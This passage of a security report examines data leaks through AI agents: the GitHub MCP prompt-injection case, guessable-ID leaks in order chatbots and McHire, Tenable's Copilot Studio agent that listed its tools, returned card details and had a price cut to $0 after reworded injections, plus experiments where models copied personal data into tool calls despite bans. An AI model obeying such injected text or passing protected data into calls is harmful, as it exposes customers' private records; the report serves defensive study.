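Invariant Labs proposes a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. The rule compares the repository and owner arguments of successive calls and stops the second call if they differ. It would have prevented the agent from reading the private READMEs after the `pacman` issues. But a search across repositories doesn't have to include either argument, so the short version of the rule in the post might let the agent list the names of private repositories and publish them. Invariant Labs sells the product that enforces the rule.

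### Narrower tokens

The simplest objection to the demonstration is that a fine-grained token for `pacman` alone would have stopped it. The agent could still have read the malicious issue, but not the private repositories. Beurer-Kellner agreed in the same thread that overly broad tokens were part of the problem. He added that people want general agents without having to approve access to each repository, so they grant broad access and trust the model.

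Several commenters described how this happens. One imagined a user who gives up on GitHub's 20 to 30 separate permissions and creates an older "classic" token that never expires and has access to everything. Another said they had done much the same after failing to find the right combination. A third had created a second GitHub account for a coding agent, with access only to the repositories it needed, because the agent had requested full access to the main account.

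According to the *Official Technical Assessment* by Defra, the UK government's environment department, the server's security depends entirely on the strength of its credentials. The assessment lists "scope creep", where users grant access out of habit, as a significant risk of using OAuth.

A narrow token works well for a narrow task. It doesn't help a developer who wants an agent to fix a public library using notes from a private repository, because that job requires access to both. It also doesn't protect private data that reaches the model from another source, such as an email tool in the same session.

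### GitHub's later controls

DevClass's report on the demonstration quotes no statement from GitHub. GitHub has since added several controls to the server, most of which address one part of the sequence.

In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning the inputs of tool calls that its remote server makes in public repositories. By default, the server blocks a call if it finds an exposed secret, but most users can override the block. The scan looks for what GitHub describes as tokens, keys and credentials. These do not include a salary or the name Jupiter Star, so the pull request would presumably have passed.

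In December, GitHub (2025) turned on a filter that removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden text in code blocks from issues and pull requests. GitHub's example of hidden text is an instruction to list the private repositories in the user's account, which requires the kind of listing call described above. The text in Invariant Labs' issue was visible, so the filter would not have removed it.

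The same release added lockdown mode, which a user has to switch on. In public repositories, the server then withholds content written by people without push access, meaning permission to change the code directly. A call to open one of their issues returns an error, and their comments are left out of the results. This targets the first row of the table. However, GitHub's announcement does not include `list_issues` among the affected tools, and Invariant Labs says the agent found the malicious text while going through the list of issues. If that tool returns the text of each issue, lockdown mode as announced would have left the route open. The gap may no longer exist, because a separate description by GitHub covers issues, pull requests, comments and discussions in general. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026), from August, describes the feature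 in similarly broad terms.

Lockdown mode prevents an agent from reading bug reports from strangers, who file many of the reports on a public project. DevClass called an early proposal for such a filter crude for this reason.

Since January, according to GitHub (2026), the server has also filtered its list of tools by the token's permissions. This keeps tools the token can't use out of the context, but a broad token still gives the same access as before.

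The control that most directly addresses the fault is a set of labels that GitHub developed with Microsoft. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* discusses this attack. With the feature enabled, the server labels each result as public or private and as trusted or untrusted, and the application tracks the labels as results enter the context. A policy can then forbid posting to a public place once the context contains both untrusted and private material. In the demonstration, the stranger's issue would have been labeled untrusted, and a search that returned even one private repository would have added private material, so the policy would have applied before the agent opened any private file.

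The server only attaches the labels, and they are off by default. The application has to enforce the policy. Microsoft describes experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding assistant, which covers only selected tools from GitHub's server.

GitHub also has a separate system, GitHub Agentic Workflows, for running agents on repositories automatically. A maintainer can list the repositories that an agent may reach and set a minimum level of trust for the people whose content it reads. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* states that the trust filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos", because the system records where private data goes but does not yet block it. A workflow restricted to `pacman` could not have read the private repositories. A workflow with access to all the repositories, including the private ones, would depend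 on the trust filter to keep out the stranger's issue. For agents that sort incoming bug reports, GitHub Next suggests a lower trust setting, which excludes accounts with no history but admits anyone who has contributed before.

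## Guessable record numbers in two order chatbots and the McHire hiring platform

In the GitHub demonstration, the attacker didn't have to guess a repository's name because the agent could list repositories. Many customer-service chatbots can't list orders. They take an order number and return the order, so an outsider has to guess the numbers to get other people's orders. How long this takes depends mostly on how the company numbers its records. GitHub's back end checked the user's rights, but the three systems described here returned records to anyone who supplied a valid identifier.

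### A shop chatbot and six-digit order numbers

In a November 2025 Medium post, Sumit Shah described a public chatbot that gave out other customers' order details. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian use the case as their documented example of IDOR through a language model.

The chatbot accepted order numbers in ordinary sentences. The model extracted the number, and the application passed it to a function that looked it up in the orders table. No step established who was asking or whose order it was. Every order number was a fixed prefix followed by six digits, so an outsider could guess plausible numbers, with no limit on how many they tried.

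Shah asked the chatbot for the contact details on one order and got an email address. Later, Shah asked for delivery locations, full street addresses and, in a single message, the shipping details of several orders. The chatbot answered these requests too, giving out other customers' data.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call the opening request a prompt injection, but it was close to a plain question, like the one that first worked on Quarkslab's medical assistant. It used an odd phrase for "email address", perhaps to get around a rule against giving those out, though they don't say whether the chatbot had such a rule.

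An outside user sees only the first and last of the four steps, what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian give the look-up function and the database query only as illustrations, so their account of the two middle steps may be a reconstruction, though the replies would be hard to explain otherwise. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also don't name the shop or say how many records came back. Shah's title puts the exposure at thousands of customer records.

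### Yuma AI's chatbot

Yuma AI supplies online shops with a chatbot called Chat AI. The security company Tenable (2026) found that anyone could get a customer's purchased items and shipping address from it, without logging in, by giving either an email address or an order number.

Tenable's advisory, TRA-2026-35, documents only the input and the result. The model's tool call and the missing back-end check are inferences. The advisory doesn't give the format of the order numbers, so it is unclear whether someone could have collected orders in bulk by guessing them.

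Email addresses pose a different risk because people share them widely. Someone who knew a customer's email address and suspected which shop they used could have learned where the customer lived by asking the chatbot one question. A shop could reduce this risk by requiring both the email address and the order number, but that is still weaker than a login because anyone who sees an order confirmation has both.

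Tenable rates the flaw as high severity. It listed "No known solution" in mid-June 2026 and had not changed the entry by 3 August. Yuma AI runs the chatbot as an online service and could have fixed the flaw for every shop without publishing a notice, so the flaw may no longer be open. A shop can't repair the service itself, but it can remove the chatbot.

A fault in a shared product can affect many sites at once. In *Wild Chatbots*, Landerer, Martinez and colleagues found 3,094 websites using 20 chatbot plug-ins in web-crawl data from July 2024. Eight of the plug-ins, used on more than 1,500 sites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor without verifying it, so a visitor could forge earlier messages. The researchers don't report testing order look-ups, but if a chatbot confirms a customer's identity in conversation, a forged history could show that the customer had already passed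 the check.

### McHire, where no model made the request

McHire is the recruitment site of most McDonald's franchisees. Its chatbot Olivia, built by Paradox.ai, collects applicants' contact details and shift preferences. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (ian.sh), the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry describe how they accessed other applicants' data in June 2025.

The researchers first tried prompt injection on the chatbot, Olivia, but it failed because Olivia seemed to be limited to prepared responses. The applicants' side of the site made no requests worth examining. They then noticed a login link for Paradox staff and got in with "123456" as both username and password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant, where they could see how the system worked but not any real applicant's data.

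Next, they applied for one of the test restaurant's jobs and opened their application from the restaurant's side. The page fetched it through an internal interface using a number, `lead_id`, which was about 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, the interface returned a real applicant's data, including the applicant's name, email address, phone number, home address and everything entered in the forms. It also returned a token for logging in to the site as that applicant, which gave access to the raw chat.

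The weak password and the missing check were separate faults. The password only gave access to a test restaurant, though Krebs on Security (2025) attributes the exposure of 64 million records to it. According to Carroll and Curry, anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have reached the records, presumably including the manager of a real restaurant.

The figure of 64 million seems to come from the size of the record numbers. Computing's *McDonald’s AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants’ details* confirms that McHire issued these numbers in sequence. However, Paradox says in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that most of the chat records had no connection to a candidate and contained no personal data. If so, fewer than about 32 million of the 64 million records contained personal data.

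Carroll and Curry retrieved seven records, and Paradox says five of them contained personal data. This is weak evidence that most records did. If half of all records contained personal data, a random sample of seven would include five or more of them about 23% of the time. These seven were also probably close together in the sequence, not a random sample. Fox News reports that nobody confirmed the 64 million figure and that Paradox found no sign of large-scale collection.

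Paradox revoked the password within two hours of the researchers' report and says it also fixed the interface within a few hours. Its earlier penetration tests, in which hired testers attack a system to find its faults, had missed the problem.

### What a model adds to guessing

| | Shah's shop chatbot | Yuma AI | McHire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the identifier | Outsider, by guessing | Outsider, who knew or guessed it | Researchers, by counting down |
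| What sent it to the back end | The chatbot | The chatbot | The researchers' own request |
| Login needed | No | No | Yes, a restaurant account |
| Records per request | Several | Not stated | One, as far as they describe |

McHire shows that this kind of leak can happen without a language model. Its interface did not check whether a record belonged to the person requesting it, and the record numbers were sequential. Both would have been true even if applicants had filled in paper forms that someone typed up. Security Research Labs, a consultancy, writes on its site that the most severe flaws in AI assistants often have nothing to do with prompt injection or manipulating the model. It bases this on its own reviews, including one in which an assistant's public web page led to a back end running in debugging mode.

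In Shah's case, the model made the flaw easier to reach. Carroll and Curry needed a staff login to discover the request that contained `lead_id`, and they had to know how to alter it. The shop chatbot let the public run a similar look-up by typing in a text box, without an account or any knowledge of the internal interface. Users could ask for several orders in one sentence.

An attacker may not need to guess record numbers if the model has a broader tool. Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* describes a client's public chatbot that offered, unprompted, to fetch the first 100 entries in a table. The tester accepted and received 100 rows of sensitive customer data. Every attempt to push the chatbot outside its limits had failed, so it leaked the data while working as its developers had configured it.

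But a model is a poor tool for collecting records in bulk, because it takes seconds to reply, may refuse, and might omit fields that the back end returned. An attacker who can reach the interface directly, as Carroll and Curry could, would have no reason to go through a chatbot.

### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose that K live records are scattered at random among N possible numbers. Each new number that an attacker tries has a K/N chance of selecting a record, so m different tries find about

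m × K / N

records on average. N is the number of values the attacker still has to consider, which may be much smaller than the number the format allows.

A six-digit order number has 1,000,000 possible values. Suppose a shop has 20,000 orders on file and picked their numbers at random. On average, one guess in 50 would succeed, so 1,000 guesses would find about 20 orders. Fifty guesses would find at least one order about 64% of the time. At five seconds per reply, trying all million numbers in one conversation would take about 58 days. Asking for ten orders in each message would cut this to about six days, if replies take no longer, and also running ten conversations at once would cut it to about 14 hours.

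If the shop issued the same numbers in order, the attacker can place a small order, read the number on the receipt and count down from it. Almost every try succeeds, because nearly all the numbers just below a recent one are in use. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call the format predictable but don't say whether the shop issued its numbers in order, so either calculation could apply to Shah's case.

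McHire's record numbers were sequential. If every number up to 64,185,742 had a record, every guess in that range would find one, and requesting all of them at ten a second would take about 74 days. If fewer than half of the records contained personal data, as Paradox says, 1,000 guesses would find fewer than 500 records with personal data on average.

A random universally unique identifier (UUID) has 128 bits, of which six are fixed and 122 are random, so there are 2^122, or about 5.3 × 10^36, possible values. With 64 million records on file, an attacker would need about 8.3 × 10^28 tries per record found. At a billion tries a second, that would take over two trillion years.

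| Numbering | Live records (K) | Possible values (N) | Tries per record found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six random digits | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 50 |
| Nine random digits | 20,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Unbroken sequence of McHire's length | 64,185,742 | 64,185,742 | 1 |
| Random UUID | 64,185,742 | 5.3 × 10^36 | 8.3 × 10^28 |
| Random UUID that has leaked | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Longer random numbers help only up to a point, as the nine-digit row shows. EC-Council, a security-training organisation, warns in *What Is an Insecure Direct Object Reference (IDOR)?* that an attacker can still brute-force nine-digit numbers. At 100 requests a second, a program would find a live record about every eight minutes.

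In the last row, the attacker has seen one UUID in a forwarded email, a log file or an assistant's reply, so they don't need to guess it. If the back end doesn't check who is asking, one call returns that record. The other 64 million records are as hard to find as before.

### Random identifiers and the advice not to trust them

OWASP recommends random, unpredictable identifiers for records. Its prevention list, as reproduced on the security wiki NetrunSecurity, puts this advice after the instruction to check access in every function. But *RFC 9562*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for universally unique identifiers (UUIDs), warns developers not to assume that UUIDs are hard to guess. It also forbids using them as security capabilities, which it defines as identifiers "whose mere possession grants access".

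A developer can follow both pieces of advice by issuing random UUIDs and still checking authorization on every request, because OWASP's advice concerns how to number records and the IETF's concerns what should determine who gets one. Rapid7's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* (2023) describes random identifiers as an additional hardening measure, and CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint advisory by American and Australian security agencies, recommends both measures in the same list.

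Unguessable identifiers are worth having because developers forget authorization checks. Prynn (2021), in *Toxic Tokens*, notes that no framework or design pattern prevents authorization flaws at a fundamental level, as some do for other common web flaws. In an application with hundreds of functions, one is likely to lack a check, and unguessable identifiers make that function much harder to exploit. Prynn warns in the title that using UUIDs as the authorization is dangerous, even if they are cryptographically random.

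Some UUIDs are also much easier to guess than the 122-bit figure suggests, because the standard defines several versions:

- Version 4 is the random one. The IETF recommends it wherever an application uses UUIDs in a security operation.
- Version 7 begins with the time of creation in milliseconds, followed by 74 random bits. It's still very hard to guess, but it reveals roughly when somebody created the record.
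- Version 1 combines a timestamp with two other fields. If a server keeps those two fields the same, an attacker who has one of its UUIDs only needs the time. The timestamp counts in units of 100 nanoseconds, so a record from a known second has 10 million possible values, as many as a seven-digit number.
- Versions 3 and 5 are hashes of a name, such as a web address. If a company made customer identifiers this way from email addresses, anyone who knew an address and the method could calculate the identifier.

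The prohibition on using UUIDs as capabilities is compatible with Hardy's support for capabilities. In the systems he had in mind, the operating system held the capabilities, and a program could use one without being able to write it out as text. A UUID lacks this protection because it is text that a model can copy.

Random identifiers are also likely to pass through the model's context more often than short ones. A customer can read an order number from a receipt and type it into a chat, but hardly anyone will type 32 hexadecimal digits. The application has to search for the UUID, and the result enters the model's context unless the developer keeps the value on the server. Order numbers are short because customers, couriers and support staff need to handle them, so a shop that adopts UUIDs internally will probably keep its short numbers. If the chatbot still accepts those, the UUIDs don't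 protect against guessing.

The IETF also notes that people can't tell at a glance whether someone has slightly altered a UUID to point to a different object. This weakens designs that ask the user to approve each tool call. Priya would probably notice 48214 in place of 48213, but not one changed digit in a UUID.

### Replies that reveal which records exist

A back end that refuses to return a record can still reveal that the record exists. Suppose the wholesaler fixes `get_invoice` so that it checks whether each invoice belongs to the logged-in customer. When Priya asks for invoice 48214, the assistant replies that she isn't allowed to see it. When she asks for 91000, it replies that there is no such invoice. She now knows that 48214 belongs to another customer and 91000 is unused.

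When record numbers are sequential, a few such replies can reveal how much business a company does. An outsider can find the highest number in use by asking about 500,000, then about 250,000 or 750,000 depending on the reply, and halving the range each time. This takes about 20 questions for a six-digit number. Repeating the search a week later shows how many invoices the company issued that week. McHire revealed something similar without any refusals, since a single new application had a number above 64 million.

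If a shop's chatbot answers "please log in to see this customer's orders" for some email addresses and "no customer found" for others, anyone can check whether an acquaintance shops there.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested a related leak in their own ticket-shop application. The attacker told the assistant to contact a particular port on the server (a numbered entry point for network connections) and judged from its reply whether a program was listening there. In ten trials per model, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1 gave the attacker an answer ten times, Qwen3 Coder 480B nine times and GPT-oss 120B three times. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The test covered network services rather than records and used fairly simple prompts, but it shows that an outsider can infer a yes-or-no answer from an assistant's wording.

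The remedy is to make the two cases look the same. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that an application search only the objects the current user may access. For Priya, the database would search only Harrow Foods' invoices and find neither 48214 nor 91000, so the tool would return "no matching invoice on your account" for both.

The tool has to hide the difference between error codes before its result reaches the model. If the back end sends the model two different codes and the developer relies on the system prompt to keep them secret, the model may still explain the difference to a user who asks why the request failed. The developer can record the true reason in a log outside the model's context. The drawback is that a customer who has logged in with the wrong account gets a less helpful message.

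### What rate limits change

A rate limit caps how many requests someone can make in a given time. In the formula above, it reduces m, the number of tries, but does not change K/N, so how well it works depends on how the records are numbered.

Suppose a chatbot accepts 20 messages an hour from each visitor, or 480 a day. A visitor who asks for one order per message would find about ten orders a day if 20,000 orders were scattered among a million numbers, and 480 a day if the order numbers ran in an unbroken sequence. If the orders had random UUIDs, the visitor would find none even without the limit.

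The limit would be more reliable if it counted the records that the back end returns. Shah asked for several orders in one message, so a limit on messages would have allowed many more look-ups than it appeared to. Visitors to a public chatbot are also hard to tell apart. An attacker can get around a limit per conversation by starting a new one, and a limit per network address by using several addresses.

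Failed look-ups are a useful warning sign mainly when identifiers are hard to guess. Semgrep's *The OWASP API Security Top Ten* advises raising an alert and blocking the sender's address at once when a request contains an identifier the system never issued. Someone guessing UUIDs would trigger this immediately, but someone counting down through a sequence like McHire's hardly ever would.

This rule needs adjusting for a chatbot, because the back end receives every request from the chatbot's own server, and blocking that address would cut off all customers. A request may also fail because the model made up the number while helping an honest user. It is safer for the application to pass along the user or session behind each call, so that only that session is slowed or stopped after several failures.

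A rate limit would not have stopped someone from asking Yuma AI's chatbot about one known email address, since this takes a single request. Limits can also lead attackers to look for leaked identifiers instead of guessing them. The bug bounty hunter remmy9 found that a website returned other users' AI-generated document summaries to anyone who knew the file names. A strict rate limit made guessing the names impractical, so remmy9 searched the rest of the application for a place that disclosed them.

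## A travel agent built in Copilot Studio that listed its own functions

Before reporting the flaw in Yuma AI's chatbot, Tenable built its own chatbot in a research environment, gave it invented customers and card numbers, and tried to get other customers' records out of it. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes how the agent listed its functions and then returned card details from three bookings.

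### The set-up

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building agents without writing code. The builder, whom Microsoft calls the maker, writes the agent's instructions in ordinary language and adds ready-made tools. Many of these tools work with other Microsoft products, such as SharePoint, which companies use to store files and lists.

The researchers put the dummy records in SharePoint and built an agent to handle travel bookings without human help. The agent had three SharePoint tools: `create item` to record a new booking, `get item` to fetch one so the agent could send a summary, and `update item` to change one. It also had a price list for extras such as spa days.

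According to Watson (2025), in *Tenable hack of Copilot AI agent exposes fraud risks*, the agent was instructed not to disclose anything or change a booking until it had verified the customer's identity.

### What happened

The researchers asked the agent which tools it had, and it refused to say. They then reworded the request to look like part of the agent's own instructions, a known form of prompt injection, and the agent named and described every action it could perform.

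The researchers had given the agent `get item` instead of the similar tool `get items` so that a customer could see only one reservation at a time. But when they next asked for several reservations by ID, the agent ran `get item` several times and put all the results in one message. A request for reservations 23 to 25 returned the credit card information for each. The researchers also found that `update item` could change the price field, and they used another injection to cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

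Tenable's account covers all four steps of the leak. The researchers typed the identifiers, the agent used them in repeated calls, SharePoint returned the records, and the card details appeared in the chat. But the account describes only one agent and doesn't give a success rate or name the model. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* lists GPT-4.1 as the default model from late October 2025, and makers have since been able to choose newer ones. Tenable also sells a product for securing AI systems.

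Watson reports that the agent disclosed the card details after receiving malicious instructions. Tenable describes the request as a straightforward prompt with "no tricks, no hacks". If Tenable is right, a plain question was enough to get past the identity rule.

### Several calls in one turn

Judging by its name, the omitted `get items` function would have been a listing call, like the repository search in the GitHub demonstration, and could have returned bookings to someone who had no reservation IDs. With `get item`, the user has to supply each ID, but this gives little protection when the IDs are small whole numbers, because a customer with booking 24 can try 23 and 25.

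The one-record limit also applied to each call, not to the whole conversation. A model can request several tool calls before it replies, and the application runs them all. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* describes the attacker as supplying multiple IDs in one request. The attacker did send them in one chat message, but the agent split it into separate calls, each of which would have passed a schema that allowed only one ID per call.

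A limit per conversation would have to count the records returned, as with the order chatbots. That limit would have kept the agent from returning the second and third bookings, but the first could still have belonged to a stranger.

### What a tool list gives away

Developers write tool declarations to describe to the model what each function does and which values to supply. An outsider looking for a way into the back end needs the same information.

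A function's name shows what the function does. From `update item`, a customer could tell that the agent could edit booking records as well as read them. Descriptions often add when the function applies and which system it uses. Argument names show which identifier to supply, and the schema may give its format. For example, anyone who reads the wholesaler's `get_invoice` declaration can see that it takes a five-digit invoice number.

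Arguments can also reveal options that a user might not think to ask for. The document manager in Metula's case accepted an owner's name and a setting to include sensitive documents. A user who saw its list of arguments would have known about both.

Sometimes the declaration itself contains confidential information. Suppose Wyke Engineering's search tool had a `project` argument that accepted only certain values. The declaration would have to list those values, which could include an unannounced project. Names of data sources can be useful to an attacker too. In a test described on the Cloud Security Alliance site, the attacker used a data source's name to extract all of its roughly ten rows from a replica of a company's agent.

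Tenable's demonstration shows that a tool list can leak, but not that the card details leaked because of it. The researchers had built the agent and already knew its tools. A real customer would also expect bookings to have reference numbers, and could ask about other numbers without knowing that a function called `get item` existed. The list was probably more useful for the price change, since few customers would guess that a chatbot could edit the booking record directly.

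### The case for treating tool lists as public

A function that checks whether the requester may have a record will deny access to an outsider, even one who knows its name, description and arguments. Cryptographers similarly design ciphers on the assumption that the opponent knows the method and lacks only the key. On this view, a company worried about its tool list should put its effort into the access checks in its functions.

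Many tool lists are hardly secret. GitHub's are public, and SharePoint's `get item` has the same name for every company that uses it. In November 2025, Microsoft previewed ready-made groups of SharePoint and Outlook tools, so an outsider might guess much of what an agent has. Hiding the list is also difficult, because the model needs it in context to use the tools. Tenable's agent at first refused to disclose its list, but did so when the researchers reworded the request.

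The argument depends on the functions making the check, and some don't. Gomez (2026), in *Copilot Studio*, describes an order-processing demo with three agents that shared one MCP server. Gomez gave four of the server's eight tools to the sales agent, two to the finance agent and two to the inventory agent, and Copilot Studio enforced the division. The finance agent could not call `get_inventory`, even under prompt injection, because the tool was not in its list.

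Gomez then looked for the matching check on the server and found no authentication. Copilot Studio's connection to the server had no credential to send either. While the server was online, anyone with its web address could use all eight tools, so keeping the address secret was the server's only protection.

For any restriction on tools, Gomez suggests asking who enforces it "when the caller is not the agent". Asking this would identify an unprotected server, but Tenable's agent had a different problem, because the request came through the agent and the agent used only the tools it had. A back end that serves many customers also has to establish which customer is making the request.

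Developers can still reasonably discourage an agent from printing its tool list, because the list makes any function that lacks a check easier to find. But they should remove a confidential project name from the declaration entirely, since a check on the function can't hide a name the model has already repeated.

### An identity rule in the prompt

Tenable's agent had an instruction to verify identity, but the model needed a trusted record to check a name or email address against. If the booking was the only such record, the model had to run `get item` first, which would put the card details in its context before it had verified the user.

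A correct name for booking 23 would also show nothing about bookings 24 and 25, so the model would have to repeat the comparison for each booking. A travelling companion might know the name too, so a match wouldn't prove the user's identity.

When SharePoint receives a request for an item, it checks whether the login behind the request may read that item. The request doesn't include what the model asked the customer or what the customer answered, so SharePoint would return the same booking whether the model had checked the customer's identity carefully or not at all.

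A firmer instruction may make a model refuse more often. One did in Quarkslab's medical assistant, until the malicious web page got around it. In both systems, the model that decided whether to refuse was also reading the attacker's text.

Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data* calls the fault a critical vulnerability in the Copilot Studio platform, while Petri attributes it to how the agent interprets natural language, not to the platform's code. Petri is closer, because the researchers chose the tools, the data and the instructions. But the agent correctly interpreted the request for bookings 23 to 25 and fetched exactly those. The set-up lacked a check that the person asking for each booking owned it.

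### Whose access the agent used

Tenable does not specify whose login the agent used for SharePoint. In Copilot Studio, the maker can set a tool to use maker-provided credentials, so that it runs under the maker's account whoever is chatting, or end-user credentials, so that the agent asks the user to sign in to the connected service and the tool runs under that user's account. Microsoft warns that maker-provided credentials can let users retrieve information that only the maker's account has access to.

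A travel agent for the public would probably run on the maker's credentials, because customers rarely have accounts on a company's SharePoint. But the test may not have distinguished between the two settings. The researchers had created the file, so if they also chatted from the account that owned it, SharePoint would have returned every booking under either setting.

### Microsoft's response and the current settings

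Tenable's post includes no response from Microsoft, and neither do the reports by Watson, Petri and Ynetnews. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) published general advice on ten common mistakes in Copilot Studio agents, including missing authentication and excessive privileges.

Copilot Studio has separate settings for how users sign in to an agent and which credentials its tools use. An agent can be open to users without a sign-in, or it can require one through Microsoft or another identity provider. According to Microsoft, anyone with the link can chat with an agent that has no sign-in. When users sign in, the maker can use their ID in the agent's conversation steps, but the tools may still run under the maker's account.

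The table shows how these settings apply when a customer who owns booking 23 asks for booking 24, if the maker has not added a separate check.

| Sign-in to the agent | Credentials for SharePoint | Likely result for booking 24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Maker's | Returned |
| Required | Maker's | Returned |
| None | User's | The tool does not work |
| Required | User's, and every customer can read the whole file | Returned |
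| Required | User's, and each customer can read only their own bookings | Refused |

End-user credentials therefore help only if SharePoint's permissions separate one customer's bookings from another's. Microsoft recommends end-user credentials for data that only certain people may see, and suggests the maker's credentials for low-risk tools such as a weather forecast.

By default, makers may choose either kind. Administrators can remove the maker's option with a control that Microsoft released in preview in September 2025. A copy of Microsoft's notice hosted by itelio gives 25 August 2026 as the date for general availability, with the restriction off by default. Turning it on changes every affected agent at once, and agents that run on a schedule then fail because no user is present to sign in. Microsoft supports user sign-in for tools on a company's own website and in Teams, for example,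 but not in mobile apps. Administrators can also block agents that require no sign-in, using a separate preview control, according to Microsoft.

Microsoft also gives agents their own identities in Entra, its login service. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that every new agent now gets one automatically, though Microsoft's pages give both May and July 2026 as the start date. In October, Moore's *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive* (2026) announced accounts for agents. KBY Technologies says these include a mailbox and a presence in Teams.

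An administrator can use an agent's identity to limit its connections. This could restrict the travel agent to the bookings file, whereas a maker's account might give it access to much more. But the agent would still need every customer's booking to do its job, so the identity alone would not stop one customer from accessing another's reservation.

Tenable's recommendation to set permissions according to the agent's purpose has the same limitation. Its advice to split up sensitive data would have reduced the damage more. If the card numbers had been in a file the agent couldn't open, the request for reservations 23 to 25 would have returned three bookings without card numbers.

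## Experiments on what models put into tool arguments

Tenable, Quarkslab and Invariant Labs did not report success rates for their demonstrations. Several experiments from 2026 each ran one set-up many times with several models and counted how often a model included a value it should have left out of a tool call. Some also tested whether a firmer prompt changed the result.

### Personal details copied into a call

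Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested whether a model copies personal details into a tool call when it can read them but a policy forbids passing them on. The model had to draft a product offer by filling in one tool's arguments. Its context included an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and the tool had fields that could hold all four.

The researchers varied two parts of the surrounding text, the pressure to include the details and the privacy policy. Pressure had six levels. At the lowest, the model saw only the empty fields. Higher levels added a memo claiming that the details were required, then that leaving them out would block the launch, and finally that a compliance lead wanted them included regardless of other instructions. The privacy policy had four levels, from no rule to a ban that took priority over any memo.

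Each of the five models went through all 24 combinations once, for a total of 120 sessions. The table gives the number of sessions in which at least one of the four details appeared in the tool arguments. Each cell for a single model and policy covers six sessions.

| Model | No rule | Send as little as possible | Ban on the four details | Ban that overrides memos | All 24 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
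| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 15 (62.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 (45.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 18 (75.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 (45.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 (20.8%) |
| All five | 20 of 30 (66.7%) | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 60 of 120 (50.0%) |

The strictest policy stopped both DeepSeek models from disclosing any details, but the three Claude models still disclosed details in 8 of 18 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed details as often under this policy as with no policy. When a model disclosed anything, it disclosed an average of 3.25 of the profile's four details.

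These numbers are rough because one session changes the rate in a six-session cell by almost 17 percentage points, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise from two to three means very little. The scoring program found no readable arguments in ten of Claude Haiku 4.5's sessions, but Dong and colleagues kept those sessions in the total. Of the 14 sessions it could read, five (36%) contained a disclosure, which is still the lowest rate among the five models.

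The first column measures something different from the others because the models in it had no rule to break. The results also aren't broken down by pressure level, so they don't show whether the memo caused the copying or the models filled in the fields simply because they were there. The second explanation would be more worrying for an ordinary business assistant, because the copying could then happen without an attacker.

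The researchers recorded the arguments on their own machine and never ran the tool, so their test covers the second step of a leak, in which the model fills in the call, but not the back end. An income bracket also doesn't select a record, so the results don't show whether a model would handle an invoice number the same way.

### Influence without copying

A program can find a copied value by searching the arguments for it, but this search would miss a model that let someone's income decide another value, for example by offering richer people a "luxury" product. Dong and colleagues looked for this influence with a counterfactual test, changing one fact and keeping everything else the same.

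They gave the two DeepSeek models profiles with an income of $75,000, $175,000 or $275,000, under the ban on the four details and two of the stronger memos. They ran each version five times, for 60 calls in all. If income affected the product tier, the tier should have changed with it.

The relevant tests found no statistically significant effect of income on the tool arguments. The smallest p-value was 0.118, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The arguments differed in 58 of 60 pairs of calls with different incomes, but they also differed in all 120 pairs with the same income, mostly in free wording, because models rarely write the same text twice. The product tier was "standard" in all 60 calls, and no call contained the income figure.

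To check that the test could detect an effect, the researchers ran a control in which the policy allowed the model to choose a tier by income. Both models chose the matching tier in all 15 of their calls. The tier therefore carried log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of information about income, exactly enough to distinguish three equally common incomes. This validates the method, but the negative result covers only two models and a few prompts. The researchers did not include the Claude models, which had the most trouble with the strictest policy, in this experiment.

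The researchers also searched the models' replies for wording that acknowledged the ban but made an exception to it. The DeepSeek models disclosed details in 26 sessions of the main experiment without using such wording, so someone who monitored only the replies would have missed those disclosures.

For this reason, Dong and colleagues built a monitor that inspects the arguments before the application runs the call. The application gives the monitor the tool's destination, the purpose of the task, and a record of where each protected value came from and where it may go. The monitor searches the arguments for those values and for registered derivatives, such as a product tier calculated from an income. If the policy doesn't allow a value to go to that destination, the monitor blocks the call.

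The researchers replayed 12 sessions through the monitor, which blocked all 12 calls that copied the profile. In a second replay, where the policy allowed some uses of a person's occupation, it blocked nine calls and let the three permitted ones through. This confirms that the code works as intended, but the researchers did not measure how it performs on new calls. The monitor would detect a record number only if the developer had marked it as protected, and would probably miss one that the model had made up.

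### Addresses supplied by an attacker

In that experiment, the sensitive value was already in the context. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, whose port-probing results were described earlier, tested what happens when the attacker supplies the value. Their application, TicketOracle, has an assistant that answers questions about concerts. Its only tool takes a web address and returns whatever the server fetches from it.

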